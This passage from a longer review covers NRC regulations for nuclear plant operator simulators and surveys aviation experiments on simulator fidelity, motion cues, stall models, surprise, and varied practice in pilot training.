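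The NRC requires the simulator to respond as the plant would to operators' actions and to normal conditions, disturbances and accidents. It must be good enough to run every item on the operating test and the list of 27 that is applicable to the plant. If licence applicants use it to gain experience at the controls, its core model must match the plant's most recent fuel load, because fresh fuel changes how the reactor responds. The plant must also show that crews can complete important manoeuvres without simulator errors or departures from the procedures or planned scenario.

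Plants must test this match throughout the simulator's life by comparing the simulator with the plant's actual or predicted behaviour, and they keep the results for four years or until newer ones replace them. For ordinary shutdowns, engineers can compare the simulator's curve with the plant's many recordings. No working plant has data from its own large loss of coolant, so engineers must check the simulated accident against another calculation. Both could share the same mistake, and the FAA faced much the same problem with stalls.

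The simulator also becomes a worse match for the plant when engineers change the plant. Suppose a plant replaces an old feedwater controller with a digital one that reacts faster and has a different screen. The training staff need to update the simulator's panel and model, and check whether operators have new tasks or must do old ones differently. If the simulator keeps the old controller, each training week strengthens a habit that no longer fits the plant, a problem called negative transfer.

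Part 55 requires plants to correct simulator modeling and hardware errors found through testing or scenario checks, but it sets no deadline. Plants must let the NRC review any performance test failures they have not corrected by the time of an operating test or inspection. The IAEA lists this kind of change control among the main challenges of running a simulator.

### Looser rules for new reactors

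The NRC (2026) created a second set of rules, Part 53, as an alternative for future plants, including designs that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. It took effect on 29 April 2026. Part 53 makes the systems approach compulsory and sets fewer numerical requirements. eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* contains the main requirements for individually licensed operators. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* covers operators who do not hold individual licences. They work at what the NRC calls self-reliant-mitigation facilities, plants that are supposed to control an accident without operators' help.

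| | Part 55 | Part 53, individual licence | Part 53, general licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Operating test every year and a written examination in each cycle of up to 24 months | Complete examination at least every 24 months | Plant proposes the interval, and the NRC must approve it |
| Recent work | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Plant's own programme, which the NRC must approve | Plant's own programme |
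| After a failure | NRC may require more training before the operator returns | Off duty until retrained, if necessary, and successful in a retake | Same as for an individual licence |
| Simulator | Plant-referenced, or another device or the plant itself with NRC approval | Any simulation facility with enough scope and fidelity | Same as for an individual licence |

Part 53 is stricter than Part 55 about failure. A plant must take an operator off duty after a failed or missed examination. It must also promptly report each individually licensed operator's result to the NRC and give an NRC representative the chance to attend the examination.

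In Part 53, the NRC in effect puts a simulator's functional fidelity first. People must be able to learn and demonstrate the skills they need on it, but it need not look like the control room. A simulation facility may include parts of the plant itself. This approach suits small reactors, where the whole control room might be a few screens and an exact replica would be either trivial or pointless. The simulator's model must still match the plant's fuel, whether it is used for training, for examinations or for applicants to gain experience. Plants must correct simulator errors promptly unless they can justify leaving an error because it does not impair the simulator's use.

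The change from an annual operating test to an examination every 24 months is harder to assess. Part 53 sets 24 months as the maximum interval, so a plant may test more often. But the rule itself contains no evidence that operators keep rarely used skills for two years without a test. The NRC has left plants to make that case when they propose their programmes.

The most lenient tier also conflicts with Bainbridge's advice on highly automated systems. The NRC's approach is reasonable if these plants never need an operator in an accident, but if they rarely do, operators will have little practice and perhaps long gaps between tests.

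### Revisions in 2026

In July 2026 the NRC published a draft of *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, its guidance for staff who review training programmes, which would replace the January 1993 version. The changes are mainly meant to make the guidance usable for advanced reactors and microreactors, whose developers may have small teams and no separate training department. Reviewers could accept an unusual division of roles if it still covers all the tasks in the job analysis. The draft is also meant to prepare reviewers for training that uses virtual or augmented reality.

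The draft would change less for existing large plants. Most rely on accreditation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, and the NRC accepts this accreditation as evidence that a training programme meets its rules. The draft imposes no new requirements on these plants, and they would not have to redo their job analyses. The NRC has not yet approved an equivalent accreditation scheme for advanced reactors, so its own staff would have to review those programmes.

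Under the draft, reviewers score each part of a programme 0 or 1 for whether it exists and 0 or 1 for its quality. A plant with a complete job analysis that wrongly marks a necessary task as needing no training would get a 1 for having the analysis and a 0 for its quality. Reviewers can also follow one task through every stage. For the broken tube, they might start from the training session, ask for its objective and the analysis behind that objective, and then check whether crews repeat the exercise as often as the analysis requires.

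The draft also tells reviewers to consider whether training transfers, meaning whether success in training leads to better performance on the job. It calls this criterion validity. Reviewers can read documents, interview operators and their supervisors, and watch training sessions. They may well learn from these methods that operators find a course useless for their daily work, but they can learn little about how a crew would cope with an accident the plant has never had. The public could comment on the draft until 21 August, according to the NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures* (2026).

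A larger revision may follow. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that in September the NRC proposed an overhaul of its rules for both existing and new reactors. Among many other changes, it would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The proposal is part of the NRC's response to an executive order to modernise its regulations. Alongside it, the agency issued new drafts of its operator examination standards and its guide to simulators (NRC, *Documents for Comment*). The draft examination standards would replace *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021). Comments closed on 9 November 2026.

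## Experiments on how much simulator fidelity matters

Regulators require simulators that copy an aircraft or control room in expensive detail. Researchers have tested, mostly with pilots, how much of that detail people need. In general, even a simple simulator can teach a good deal if it responds correctly in the situations that matter, and moving the whole cockpit seems to add little for experienced pilots.

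### Hours saved in the aircraft

For student pilots, researchers often measure transfer by how much flying time a simulator saves. The transfer effectiveness ratio is

(aircraft hours without the simulator − aircraft hours with it) ÷ simulator hours.

A ratio of 1 means an hour in the simulator replaces an hour in the aircraft. A negative ratio means students who used the simulator needed more flying time than those who did not, which is called negative transfer.

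Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured the ratio on a private pilot course at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned beginners to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a ground trainer for light aircraft, alongside lessons in a Piper Cherokee. They then counted the hours each student had flown before passing the final flight test.

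| Trainer hours | Average flight hours to pass | Flight hours saved | Saved per trainer hour overall | Saved per trainer hour since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved 5.16 hours in the air, or 1.72 per trainer hour. The next four saved 1.64, or 0.41 per trainer hour, and the last four saved 0.69, or 0.17 per trainer hour. The average over all 11 hours, 0.68, doesn't show how little the last four saved.

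The savings probably shrink because students soon learn what the trainer can teach, such as flying by instruments and the steps of a procedure, and have to learn the rest in the aircraft. The savings are also limited because, by Povenmire and Roscoe's estimate, instructors needed about 25 flight hours just to introduce everything in the test, however fast the student learned.

An hour with an instructor cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the Cherokee, so another hour in the trainer was worth paying for only if it saved at least 16 ÷ 22 = 0.73 flight hours. The savings fell below that between the fourth and fifth hours. If the aircraft had been expensive enough that the trainer cost a tenth as much per hour, all 11 trainer hours would have paid for themselves.

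The exact figures are uncertain, partly because they cover only the 46 of 65 students who passed. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student's flying first reached a set standard. Average savings were similar on that measure, but students varied so much that chance could explain the differences between the groups.

The results may also have depended on the instructors. In a 1969 experiment at the same institute, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11.0 flight hours, compared with 7.2 on the equivalent measure in the second experiment. The difference could be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the instructors' enthusiasm contributed. In 1969 the trainers were new and the instructors liked them, but by the second experiment the trainers often broke down and the instructors had lost patience with them.

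The ratio is less useful for recurrent training. Airlines do not teach pilots to recover from upsets in a real airliner, so a simulator has no aircraft hours to save. Researchers instead have to put people into the emergency, or something like it, and see how well they cope.

### Upset recovery in a real aircraft

*An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2009) studied student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. One group had ten hours of classroom teaching and ten hours on Microsoft Flight Simulator, a consumer program for desktop computers. A control group had neither. All the students were qualified to fly on instruments, but none had aerobatic experience.

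In the test, students closed their eyes while a safety pilot put a real aircraft into an upset, then opened them and tried to recover. Each student faced four upsets: nose high and nose low, each upright and inverted. The most important measure was how much altitude the aircraft lost before it was level again. The researchers also timed the student's first use of the throttle, first roll and whole recovery, and recorded how hard the student pulled out of the dive.

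In the first round, in a Beech Bonanza, 28 trained students handled the controls better than 30 untrained ones. For example, they recovered from the upright nose-low upset in 6.0 seconds on average, compared with 8.2 for the untrained students. But they lost about as much height. Rogers and colleagues blamed this partly on timid use of the controls, because ordinary flying calls only for small movements, and partly on their own teaching. For instance, they had taught students to level the wings before pulling out of a dive, although pilots who roll slowly lose less height if they roll and pull at the same time.

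The researchers improved the lessons and tested 25 newly trained students and 26 untrained ones in a Super Decathlon, an aerobatic aircraft. This time the trained students lost less height on average in all four upsets, significantly so in the two nose-low ones in statistical terms. The training used the same consumer program as before, so better teaching probably explains much of the improvement, although the change of aircraft may have helped too.

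The table shows the average height lost in the Decathlon, in feet, and includes a later group that also trained in a centrifuge. The last column gives the best recoveries the researchers saw from experienced pilots.

| Upset | Untrained | Flight Simulator | Centrifuge and Flight Simulator | Best by experienced pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 728 | 565 | 600 | 220 |
| Nose low, inverted | 1,069 | 949 | 885 | 350 |
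| Nose high, upright | 340 | 331 | 213 | Gained 50 |
| Nose high, inverted | 465 | 382 | 368 | Gained 30 |

The trained students were still far from good. In the inverted nose-low upset, the safety pilot had to take over from six of them and eight untrained students to keep the aircraft from exceeding its maximum speed. The averages exclude these failures. The trained students had also flown more before the experiment, about 201 hours on average compared with 161, which may explain some of their advantage.

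Flight Simulator's errors may explain why training helped less in the nose-high upsets. At the speeds of a fast dive, the program responded to the controls much as the real Decathlon did. In a nose-high upset, the aircraft is slow and close to a stall, where the program was often wrong. For example, a pilot who stalls a real Decathlon while pulling out of a dive only has to ease the stick forward slightly to recover, but in the program the pilot had to take all the load off the wings for a second or two.

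Students who learned that habit could lose altitude unnecessarily in the real aircraft. Rogers and colleagues considered the risk of negative transfer significant, though the trained students in this round did no worse than the untrained ones in the nose-high upsets. Those upsets also require control movements that ordinary pilots never make, so any trouble the students had with them may not be entirely due to the program.

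*An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training* (Leland, Rogers and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a much more realistic machine would do better. Another 25 students had the same classroom course, five hours on Flight Simulator and then sessions in a centrifuge, which spins a cockpit on an arm to produce sustained g-forces. These forces make pilots feel heavy or light, as they would in aerobatics, and even a Level D simulator cannot produce them. The manufacturer also changed the centrifuge's handling and instruments to match the Decathlon's.

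The centrifuge students beat the untrained group, but Leland and colleagues concluded that they differed very little from the students who had used only Flight Simulator. The only significant difference in altitude lost between these two trained groups was in the upright nose-high upset, where the centrifuge students lost 118 feet less. This advantage is plausible because Flight Simulator was a poor guide to that upset, but it appeared in only one of the two statistical analyses.

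The comparison was unfair to the centrifuge. Motion sickness and other problems cut students' time in it from the planned five hours to an average of 2.5, and they watched each other's sessions to make up for the lost time. They also did their training in one weekend, and some then waited as long as four weeks for the test flight. The Flight Simulator group practised for an hour a week and flew the test within two weeks of finishing. On the other hand, the company that makes the centrifuge helped run the experiment and stood to benefit from a better result.

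Both simulator groups had also spent ten hours in a classroom, so the simulators do not account for all of their improvement. *The benefits and limitations of ground-based upset-recovery training for general aviation pilots* (2012) reports a further test in which students who had only the classroom teaching also recovered better than the untrained group from the same four upsets in the Decathlon. So part of what all these students learned was probably knowledge, such as when to close the throttle and which way to roll, rather than skill at the controls.

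The results for student pilots may not hold for airline pilots. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Valerie Gawron, who tested five groups of airline pilots on eight upsets in the air. The groups had different amounts of upset training and aerobatic experience but did not differ significantly in how well they recovered. Airline courses were also much shorter than the students' course, with about four hours in the classroom and perhaps one in the simulator.

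The upsets in Gawron's experiment took place in a modified Learjet operated by the company Calspan. The jet's computers can make it handle like another aircraft, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Calspan and NASA later used the Learjet to compare training in the air with training on the ground. Test pilots and airline-type pilots practised the same upsets in the Learjet and in a moving NASA simulator, half starting with each. Both machines used essentially the same mathematical model of the aircraft, so the main differences were the motion and the view.

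*Simulation Can Be Habit Forming* (Ranaudo, 2018) reports that pilots who started with ground training did better when they first experienced upsets in the Learjet, but that ground training alone did not make them proficient enough. Pilots who trained in the Learjet learned to use its cues and recover successfully. This is better evidence for the value of training with real g-forces than the centrifuge experiment provides. But the final evaluation was also in the Learjet, which favored the pilots who had trained in it.

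Most of the pilots considered the Learjet training the most valuable, but their opinion is weak evidence. In a separate survey, described by Rogers and colleagues, pilots who had taken Calspan's course believed it had greatly improved their ability to recover, but most could not recall various details of what it had taught.

### Whether the cockpit needs to move

Most full flight simulators stand on six legs that tilt and push the cockpit. They can produce a jolt or a brief acceleration but not the sustained g-forces of an upset. In *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation*, Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman argue that requiring such costly machinery needs more justification than the intuition that simulators should move because aircraft do.

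The FAA and the Volpe Center, a US government transport research laboratory, tested that intuition. *The Effect of Simulator Motion on Pilot Training and Evaluation* (Go, Bürki-Cohen and Soja, 2000) describes the first experiment, in which experienced airline pilots did recurrent training in a Level C simulator with a wide, high-quality outside view. Half trained with the motion on and half with it off, and then all of them flew with it on.

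One exercise, an engine failure on takeoff, is a demanding test of motion because the working engine swings the nose to one side, and a pilot may feel the swing before seeing it. In *Simulator Fidelity*, Bürki-Cohen, Boothe and colleagues compared 16 pilots who had trained for this failure with simulator motion and 18 who had trained without motion.

*The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots*, by Bürki-Cohen and Go, reports that this experiment and a second one on recurrent training had similar results. With a good outside view, motion hardly affected how pilots performed when examiners evaluated them, and it did not improve the training of pilots who already knew the aircraft. A third experiment studied pilots who were learning a new aircraft. *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator* (2018) reports that across all three experiments, motion made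 no difference large enough to matter in operations, in initial or recurrent training, in a turboprop or a jumbo jet.

It also describes a trial in which six pilots qualified on a twin-engine turboprop after training only in a device that simulated motion without a moving platform. The trial shows that such training is possible, but because it had no comparison group, it cannot show whether the training is as good as training with a moving platform.

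The Volpe experiments were too small to rule out a minor benefit. A more serious reason for caution is that all the pilots had considerable flying experience, even those who were new to the aircraft. Unlike beginners, they already knew what an engine failure looks like through the window and on the instruments. Research on whole-body motion, described in AVweb's *Simulator Training*, found that motion helped less as pilots gained experience. It also helped pilots of fixed-wing aircraft much less in manoeuvres without an outside disturbance, such as a gust or the swing from a failed engine.

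However, experience may not fully protect airline pilots. They fly with the autopilot on most of the time, so a captain with 10,000 hours may have little practice at controlling an aircraft by hand in a violent gust. According to the research AVweb describes, simulator motion could therefore help even experts with such tasks, but some kinds of motion make training less effective.

The other reason is that these were quasi-transfer tests. If a platform imitates real motion badly, practising with it may give pilots little advantage even in a test that uses it, and the experiment cannot show how much accurate motion would help. Earlier researchers who tested pilots in real aircraft also found no benefit from platform motion, so the Volpe results are not peculiar to the quasi-transfer method. But those aircraft tests also do not show whether better motion would help.

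Zaal, Schroeder and Chung partly solved this problem by using NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator, which can move a cockpit much farther than an ordinary platform. They trained 61 general aviation pilots on four airline-type tasks with no motion, the motion of a small platform, the motion of a large platform, or the NASA simulator's full motion. All the pilots then took a check with full motion. Some measures of performance in the check depended on the motion a pilot had trained with, though Zaal and colleagues counted marginally significant results along with significant ones. The check still took place in a simulator, but its motion was closer to real flight than in the Volpe experiments.

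The evidence from real flight is more positive for simulator training in general than for simulator motion. A 1992 meta-analysis by Hays and colleagues supports the view that simulator training can improve performance in the aircraft. An airline could therefore be right to train pilots in simulators but still be paying for motion it doesn't need.

### How exact a stall model must be

Airlines needed simulators that stalled convincingly for full-stall training, but flight data was scarce. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues used the FAA's Level D simulator of a Boeing 737-800 to test whether a less exact model would be good enough.

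In the simulator's original stall model, the nose pitches but the aircraft barely rolls. Boeing used flight data from hundreds of real 737 stalls to build a new model in which the aircraft rolls unpredictably. The engineering company Bihrle Applied Research built another without flight data, using calculations, wind-tunnel tests of similar aircraft and advice from a test pilot with long experience of stalling 737s.

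Nine test pilots compared these three models and a fourth that added Boeing's random roll to the original. On average they somewhat agreed that any of the four could be used for training, but individual ratings of the same model ranged from very bad to good. Much of the disagreement was about roll. One pilot thought the strongest rolling went beyond anything the aircraft does and could teach pilots the wrong thing. Another liked the challenge and said the 737 occasionally behaves that way. One pilot gave the original model, which had no roll, the highest possible rating for roll.

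The test pilots agreed more about buffet, the shaking that warns of a stall. Schroeder and colleagues had more than doubled its strength, but most of the pilots still found it too weak. One said the shaking in the real aircraft makes it impossible to read the instruments.

Schroeder and colleagues then trained 45 airline pilots who were qualified on the 737, 15 on each of the three main models, until they could recover from a stall correctly. Each pilot took a check on Boeing's flight-data model, which stood in for the real aircraft. Grades and the number of accidental second stalls did not differ detectably between the groups, and the average pilot in every group reached the desired standard. In the low-altitude stall, though, average recovery times differed by 2.8 seconds between the groups trained on the two new models.

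A simple model was good enough to teach the average pilot a known procedure when an instructor was there to correct mistakes. The groups were too small to prove that the models are equally good, and the experiment did not include stalls in a real 737. Schroeder and colleagues thought that weaker pilots might depend more on the model, because their difficulties are less likely to show with a gentle one.

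Another part of the experiment supports that worry. Before the training, all 45 pilots had a briefing on stall recovery and then flew what they thought was a familiarisation approach. A 74-knot tailwind built up within five seconds and stalled the aircraft. Every pilot eventually recovered, but only 10 followed the procedure fully, and only 19 kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped. One pilot kept saying "get the nose down" without managing to do it.

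When pilots were surprised, the choice of model made a clear difference. They lost about 600 feet of altitude on average with the original model and with the one built without flight data, but more with Boeing's. The original model also led to less extreme rolling. An instructor who used it might conclude that a pilot was ready for a real stall when the simulator had only made the stall easier to handle.

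The researchers deliberately made the training less realistic in one way. The 737 has a stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column when a stall is near, and pilots are supposed to act on it at once. Because the exercise required them to continue into a full stall, the researchers switched the shaker off during the approach to the stall so that pilots would not practise the dangerous habit of ignoring it.

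A ground simulator can also make a bad recovery look acceptable. At high altitude, one pilot moved the controls so abruptly that the simulated load swung by more than 1 g. In flight, he would have felt alternately heavy and light, but the simulator could not reproduce this. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that instructors watch the airspeed display for signs of such swings and tell the pilot afterwards.

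### Which cues need to be right

The answer depends on the task, and the evidence is much better for some tasks than for others:

| Task | Cues that need to be right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first response to an upset | A view that shows whether the nose is high or low and how far the aircraft has rolled | Real flight: students learned this about as well on a desktop as in a centrifuge |
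| Flying close to a stall | How the aircraft responds to the controls | Real flight: desktop training helped less in nose-high upsets, where the program was inaccurate |
| Judging how hard to push or pull | G-forces, or at least feedback from an instructor | Mixed: the Learjet results favour real g-forces, but the centrifuge added little |
| Recognising a stall | Strong buffet | Test pilots' opinions |
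| Handling an engine failure, for experienced pilots | A good outside view, with little benefit from a moving platform | Quasi-transfer tests |

Known procedures seem to need the least physical fidelity. Ranaudo, a former NASA research pilot, recalls that in 1983 his right engine began to surge wildly as he took off into cloud with 17 passengers. He identified the failing engine, shut it down and landed on the other, and he credits his years of practicing for this emergency in simulators. This is one pilot's recollection, but it fits the experiments because the task was mostly a sequence of familiar steps.

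Functional fidelity matters more when the trainee has to learn how the system reacts. A desktop program can have good functional fidelity in one situation and poor fidelity in another, as Flight Simulator did. An overall grade therefore cannot show whether a simulator is accurate in the situation people will face, which is the useful thing to know. For the same reason, it makes sense for the FAA to approve simulators manoeuvre by manoeuvre.

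These results do not settle whether a nuclear plant needs a full replica of its control room. Operators do not feel a reactor move, so for them physical fidelity mainly means the layout and appearance of the displays and controls. Layout and appearance could be important to the task in an older control room, where an operator has to find one gauge among hundreds.

A plant could test this fairly cheaply with a quasi-transfer study, training half its crews on ordinary computer screens and half in the replica, then giving all of them an unfamiliar fault in the replica. If both groups diagnosed it equally well but the screen-trained crews took longer to find the controls, the plant could teach diagnosis on screens and keep the replica for practising the response.

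## Experiments on surprise and predictable training

In simulator training, the instructor often tells pilots which emergency is next, but in flight they get no such warning. To test how much this matters, researchers have given pilots familiar problems with and without warning, and in one experiment they made the practice itself less predictable. Surprise makes pilots noticeably worse at things they do well in a drill. Less predictable practice seems to help, but so far only with problems related to the ones they practised.

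### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In 2013 Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a test of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. In a realistic 747 simulator, the pilots faced three abnormal events that airlines regularly train for. When the events unfolded as they do in training, all 18 responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same events unfolded in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

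The researchers' explanation is that pilots practise responding to emergencies but not recognising them. If an instructor announces that an engine will fail on the next takeoff, the pilot only has to carry out the procedure, without working out what the bang and the swing mean. Geven said that recognition is a skill people need to learn. Similarly, investigators of a Boeing 747 runway accident said that crews rehearse engine failures at low speed every year, but that the exercise cannot startle anyone who knows what to expect, FlightGlobal reported.

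Given the perfect scores on the familiar versions, a proficiency check made up of them would have passed every pilot and would not have shown which pilots could cope with the unfamiliar ones.

In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au found a similar weakness using little more than a poster of a cockpit. Memory items are the first steps of certain emergency checklists, which pilots must know by heart because there may be no time to look them up. Pilots typically study them only before a proficiency check. Au, then a student who also worked for Boeing, approached 16 Boeing 737 pilots before or after their flights. He told them he was studying the aircraft's alerting system and asked them to talk through five failures. One pilot guessed the real purpose, so Au excluded that pilot's results. The other 15 had taken their last check an average of six months earlier.

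In one scenario an engine surged, disrupting the airflow through it and causing bangs and high temperatures. Only 2 of the 15 pilots found the right checklist, one of them only after Au accidentally said "surging". Pilots who paid most attention to the bangs tended to choose the checklist for a fire or severe damage, while those who paid most attention to the temperature chose one for overheating. Across the five scenarios, Au attributed 20 of the 23 wrong choices to fixating on a single cue.

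When both engines failed, several pilots also added steps of their own, and some were willing to let the engines overheat while restarting them. Overheating could permanently damage engines that had only briefly lost power in heavy rain.

Au's test had no announced version for comparison, and each pilot worked alone, with no colleague to object to a wrong choice. A pilot may also recognise a real bang more easily than a description of one. But in three of the five scenarios hardly anyone chose the wrong checklist. The pilots had most trouble when the symptoms could fit several problems, and those are also the cases where a drill leaves out the most by naming the problem in advance. First-look testing would reveal some of this difficulty, because instructors do not brief the manoeuvre.

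### The same stall, expected and unexpected

The 747 pilots may have done worse partly because the unfamiliar versions were harder, even for a pilot who expected them. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, also point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. To isolate the effect of surprise, Landman's team put 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice, once with warning and once without.

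Researchers distinguish surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A slowly drifting instrument can surprise a pilot without startling them, and a thunderclap can startle someone who expected it after seeing the lightning. Startle causes a rush of stress that can interfere with thinking and handling the controls. A surprised pilot has to replace their understanding of the situation before choosing what to do, which takes mental effort and is harder under stress.

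The pilots started with a briefing on the FAA's stall recovery procedure and then practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. They repeated the last stall until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average. As a cover story, the researchers had told them that the second half of the session would be about illusions that make pilots misjudge the aircraft's position.

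In the expected version, the pilots knew they would stall when they crossed a landmark. In the surprise version, they thought they were about to climb and report on an illusion. The researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, and as they looked down, the same tailwind cut their airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Half the pilots had the expected stall first, and the other half had the surprise stall first.

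The table shows how many of the 20 pilots carried out each part of the recovery properly.

| Part of the recovery | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Pushed soon enough and long enough to stay clear of the stall warning | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots did fewer of these things correctly when surprised, and none did more. All of them had practised stall recovery shortly before, and half had already recovered from the identical stall before the surprise. Forgetting the procedure since their last training therefore doesn't explain the worse performance.

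The pilots also reacted about two seconds later in the surprise stall and lost about 190 feet more altitude, but they were looking away from the instruments when it began, which could explain both differences. Their ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, while their anxiety ratings hardly changed. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of what was coming and had to switch. Rethinking the situation seems to have caused most of the difficulty in the simulator. In a real stall, fear would probably add to it.

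Every pilot recovered without a dramatic loss of height, so the table counts departures from a recommended procedure, not near-crashes. Many pilots also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming, which suggests that the short practice had not made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that more thorough training might protect pilots against surprise. The comparison is still cleaner than in the Boeing 737 stall experiment, where nobody flew an expected version of the surprise stall.

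### Varied and unannounced practice

If predictable drills are part of the problem, pilots who practise without knowing what will fail should cope better with a surprise. In 2018 researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, published a test of this idea with 20 airline pilots. The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them.

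All the practice concerned one principle. When one engine of such an aircraft fails, the other pulls it to one side and makes it roll. The pilot can hold it straight with the rudder and the ailerons (the surfaces on the wings that control roll), but these depend on air flowing over them. Below about 80 knots, they cannot counteract one engine at full power. A pilot who slows down to land and then adds power can therefore lose control.

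Each pilot flew 14 short runs in about 30 minutes. In six of them an engine failed during takeoff. In the other eight the pilot flew low over the runway, four times with a faulty rudder and four times with a failed engine. The two groups differed in how the researchers organised these runs:

| | Predictable group | Varied group |
|---|---|---|
| What pilots knew before each pair of runs | What would fail and how to respond | Only that something would fail |
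| Order | All runs of one kind together | The three kinds mixed |
| Conditions | Often an exact repeat | Changes in timing, wind and the side or severity of the fault |

After the first run of each pair, the researchers told the varied group what had failed and how to deal with it. Both groups therefore received the explanation, but the varied group first had to try to diagnose the failure.

This made the varied group slower at naming the fault during practice, which is unsurprising because the other pilots already knew the answer. An instructor who judged the two courses by performance during practice might well have preferred the predictable one. Airlines that use training grades to improve their courses could make the same mistake.

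The main test took place at a different airport, with a shorter runway, a row of trees to clear and a crosswind. During takeoff the right engine gradually lost more than half its power. Later, as the pilot flew a circuit back to the runway, the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each kind of fault but not both together, and the practice runs had not included a landing. To land safely, a pilot could keep the speed up, or use little power and descend more steeply. Reducing power on the good engine would also help.

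| Outcome | Predictable group | Varied group |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 | 9 |
| Landed somewhere else | 4 | 1 |
| Lost control in flight | 4 | 0 |

The pilots' use of the throttle helps explain the difference. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots near the end of the flight, pilots in the predictable group had the working engine at 56% of full throttle on average, compared with 19% in the varied group. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they lost control of the roll, which made the problem worse.

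The varied group was not significantly quicker at naming either fault in this test. Its advantage seems to have come from understanding what the fault would do as the aircraft slowed down, rather than from recognition, which Casner's team emphasised. The varied group also rated the events as easier to understand and less surprising. Perhaps these pilots learned how the aircraft behaved because they had to explain each failure for themselves, while the others learned a response to each announcement.

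The researchers used two control tests to rule out simpler explanations. In one, the pilots landed in a crosswind with a jammed rudder, which they were told about in advance, both before and after the practice. The two groups handled the controls about equally well, so the varied group had neither started with better manual skill than the other group nor gained it during the practice.

The other control test came shortly before the main one. After takeoff, the airspeed indicator began to read lower and lower, a surprise unrelated to engines or rudders. The varied group identified the fault after 118 seconds on average and the predictable group after 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had therefore already had one unpleasant surprise before the main test.

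Nine successful landings against two is a large difference, but with ten pilots in each group its true size is uncertain. Three pilots in the varied group had lost control of the roll during practice and may have learned from the fright, although the result remained significant when they were excluded. The experiment also changed the information pilots had, the order of the runs and the conditions all at once, so it cannot show which of these changes helped.

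The timing is a bigger limitation for recurrent training. The pilots took the test in the same simulator, which makes it a quasi-transfer test, and they took it right after half an hour of practice, so they had no time to forget. An airline needs to know what a pilot can still do after six months or a year. The pilots were also learning an unfamiliar aircraft. The experiment does not show whether varied practice would add less for a captain who has flown the same type for a decade, or more because years of identical drills have narrowed what the captain expects.

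### Flying through the alarms

Another experiment by the TNO group had far less striking results, partly because it changed a different part of the training. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training*, asked whether pilots should fly into a stall themselves to practise recovering from it. Doing so means ignoring alarms that they must obey in flight, and some instructors feared that this would teach pilots to respond late.

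The researchers trained 40 airline pilots for about 30 minutes each. Half reduced the power, let the aircraft slow down and waited for a set point before recovering, which was the low-speed alert, the stick shaker or a roll to 45 degrees, depending on the exercise. The other half started each exercise at that point with the simulator paused, looked over the instruments, and had to recover as soon as the simulation resumed.

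Both groups improved. In an announced stall, the average height loss fell from 3,232 feet before training to 2,842 feet afterwards, though some of this may have come from flying the same test twice. In a surprise stall, the two groups took about 2.4 and 2.5 seconds to push the nose down and showed no clear difference in how well they recovered. The groups also did about equally well when given a false stall alarm or a warning that they were about to hit the ground, and the feared negative transfer did not appear.

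Pilots who had flown into the stalls themselves felt more rushed in the surprise stall, rating time pressure at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 in the paused group. They may also have become slightly better at recognising a stall. When shown six situations and asked whether each was a stall, four pilots from the paused group mistook the shaking caused by flying too fast for a stall, and none of the pilots who had flown into the stalls did.

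The journal version, *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023), concludes that experiencing the build-up of a stall has positive effects. This is a little generous, because the difference in overall recognition scores fell just short of significance, and the researchers compared so many measures that some differences were likely to appear by chance. The experiment could also have missed real effects. The researchers calculated that their main comparisons of stall recovery had only about a 68% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

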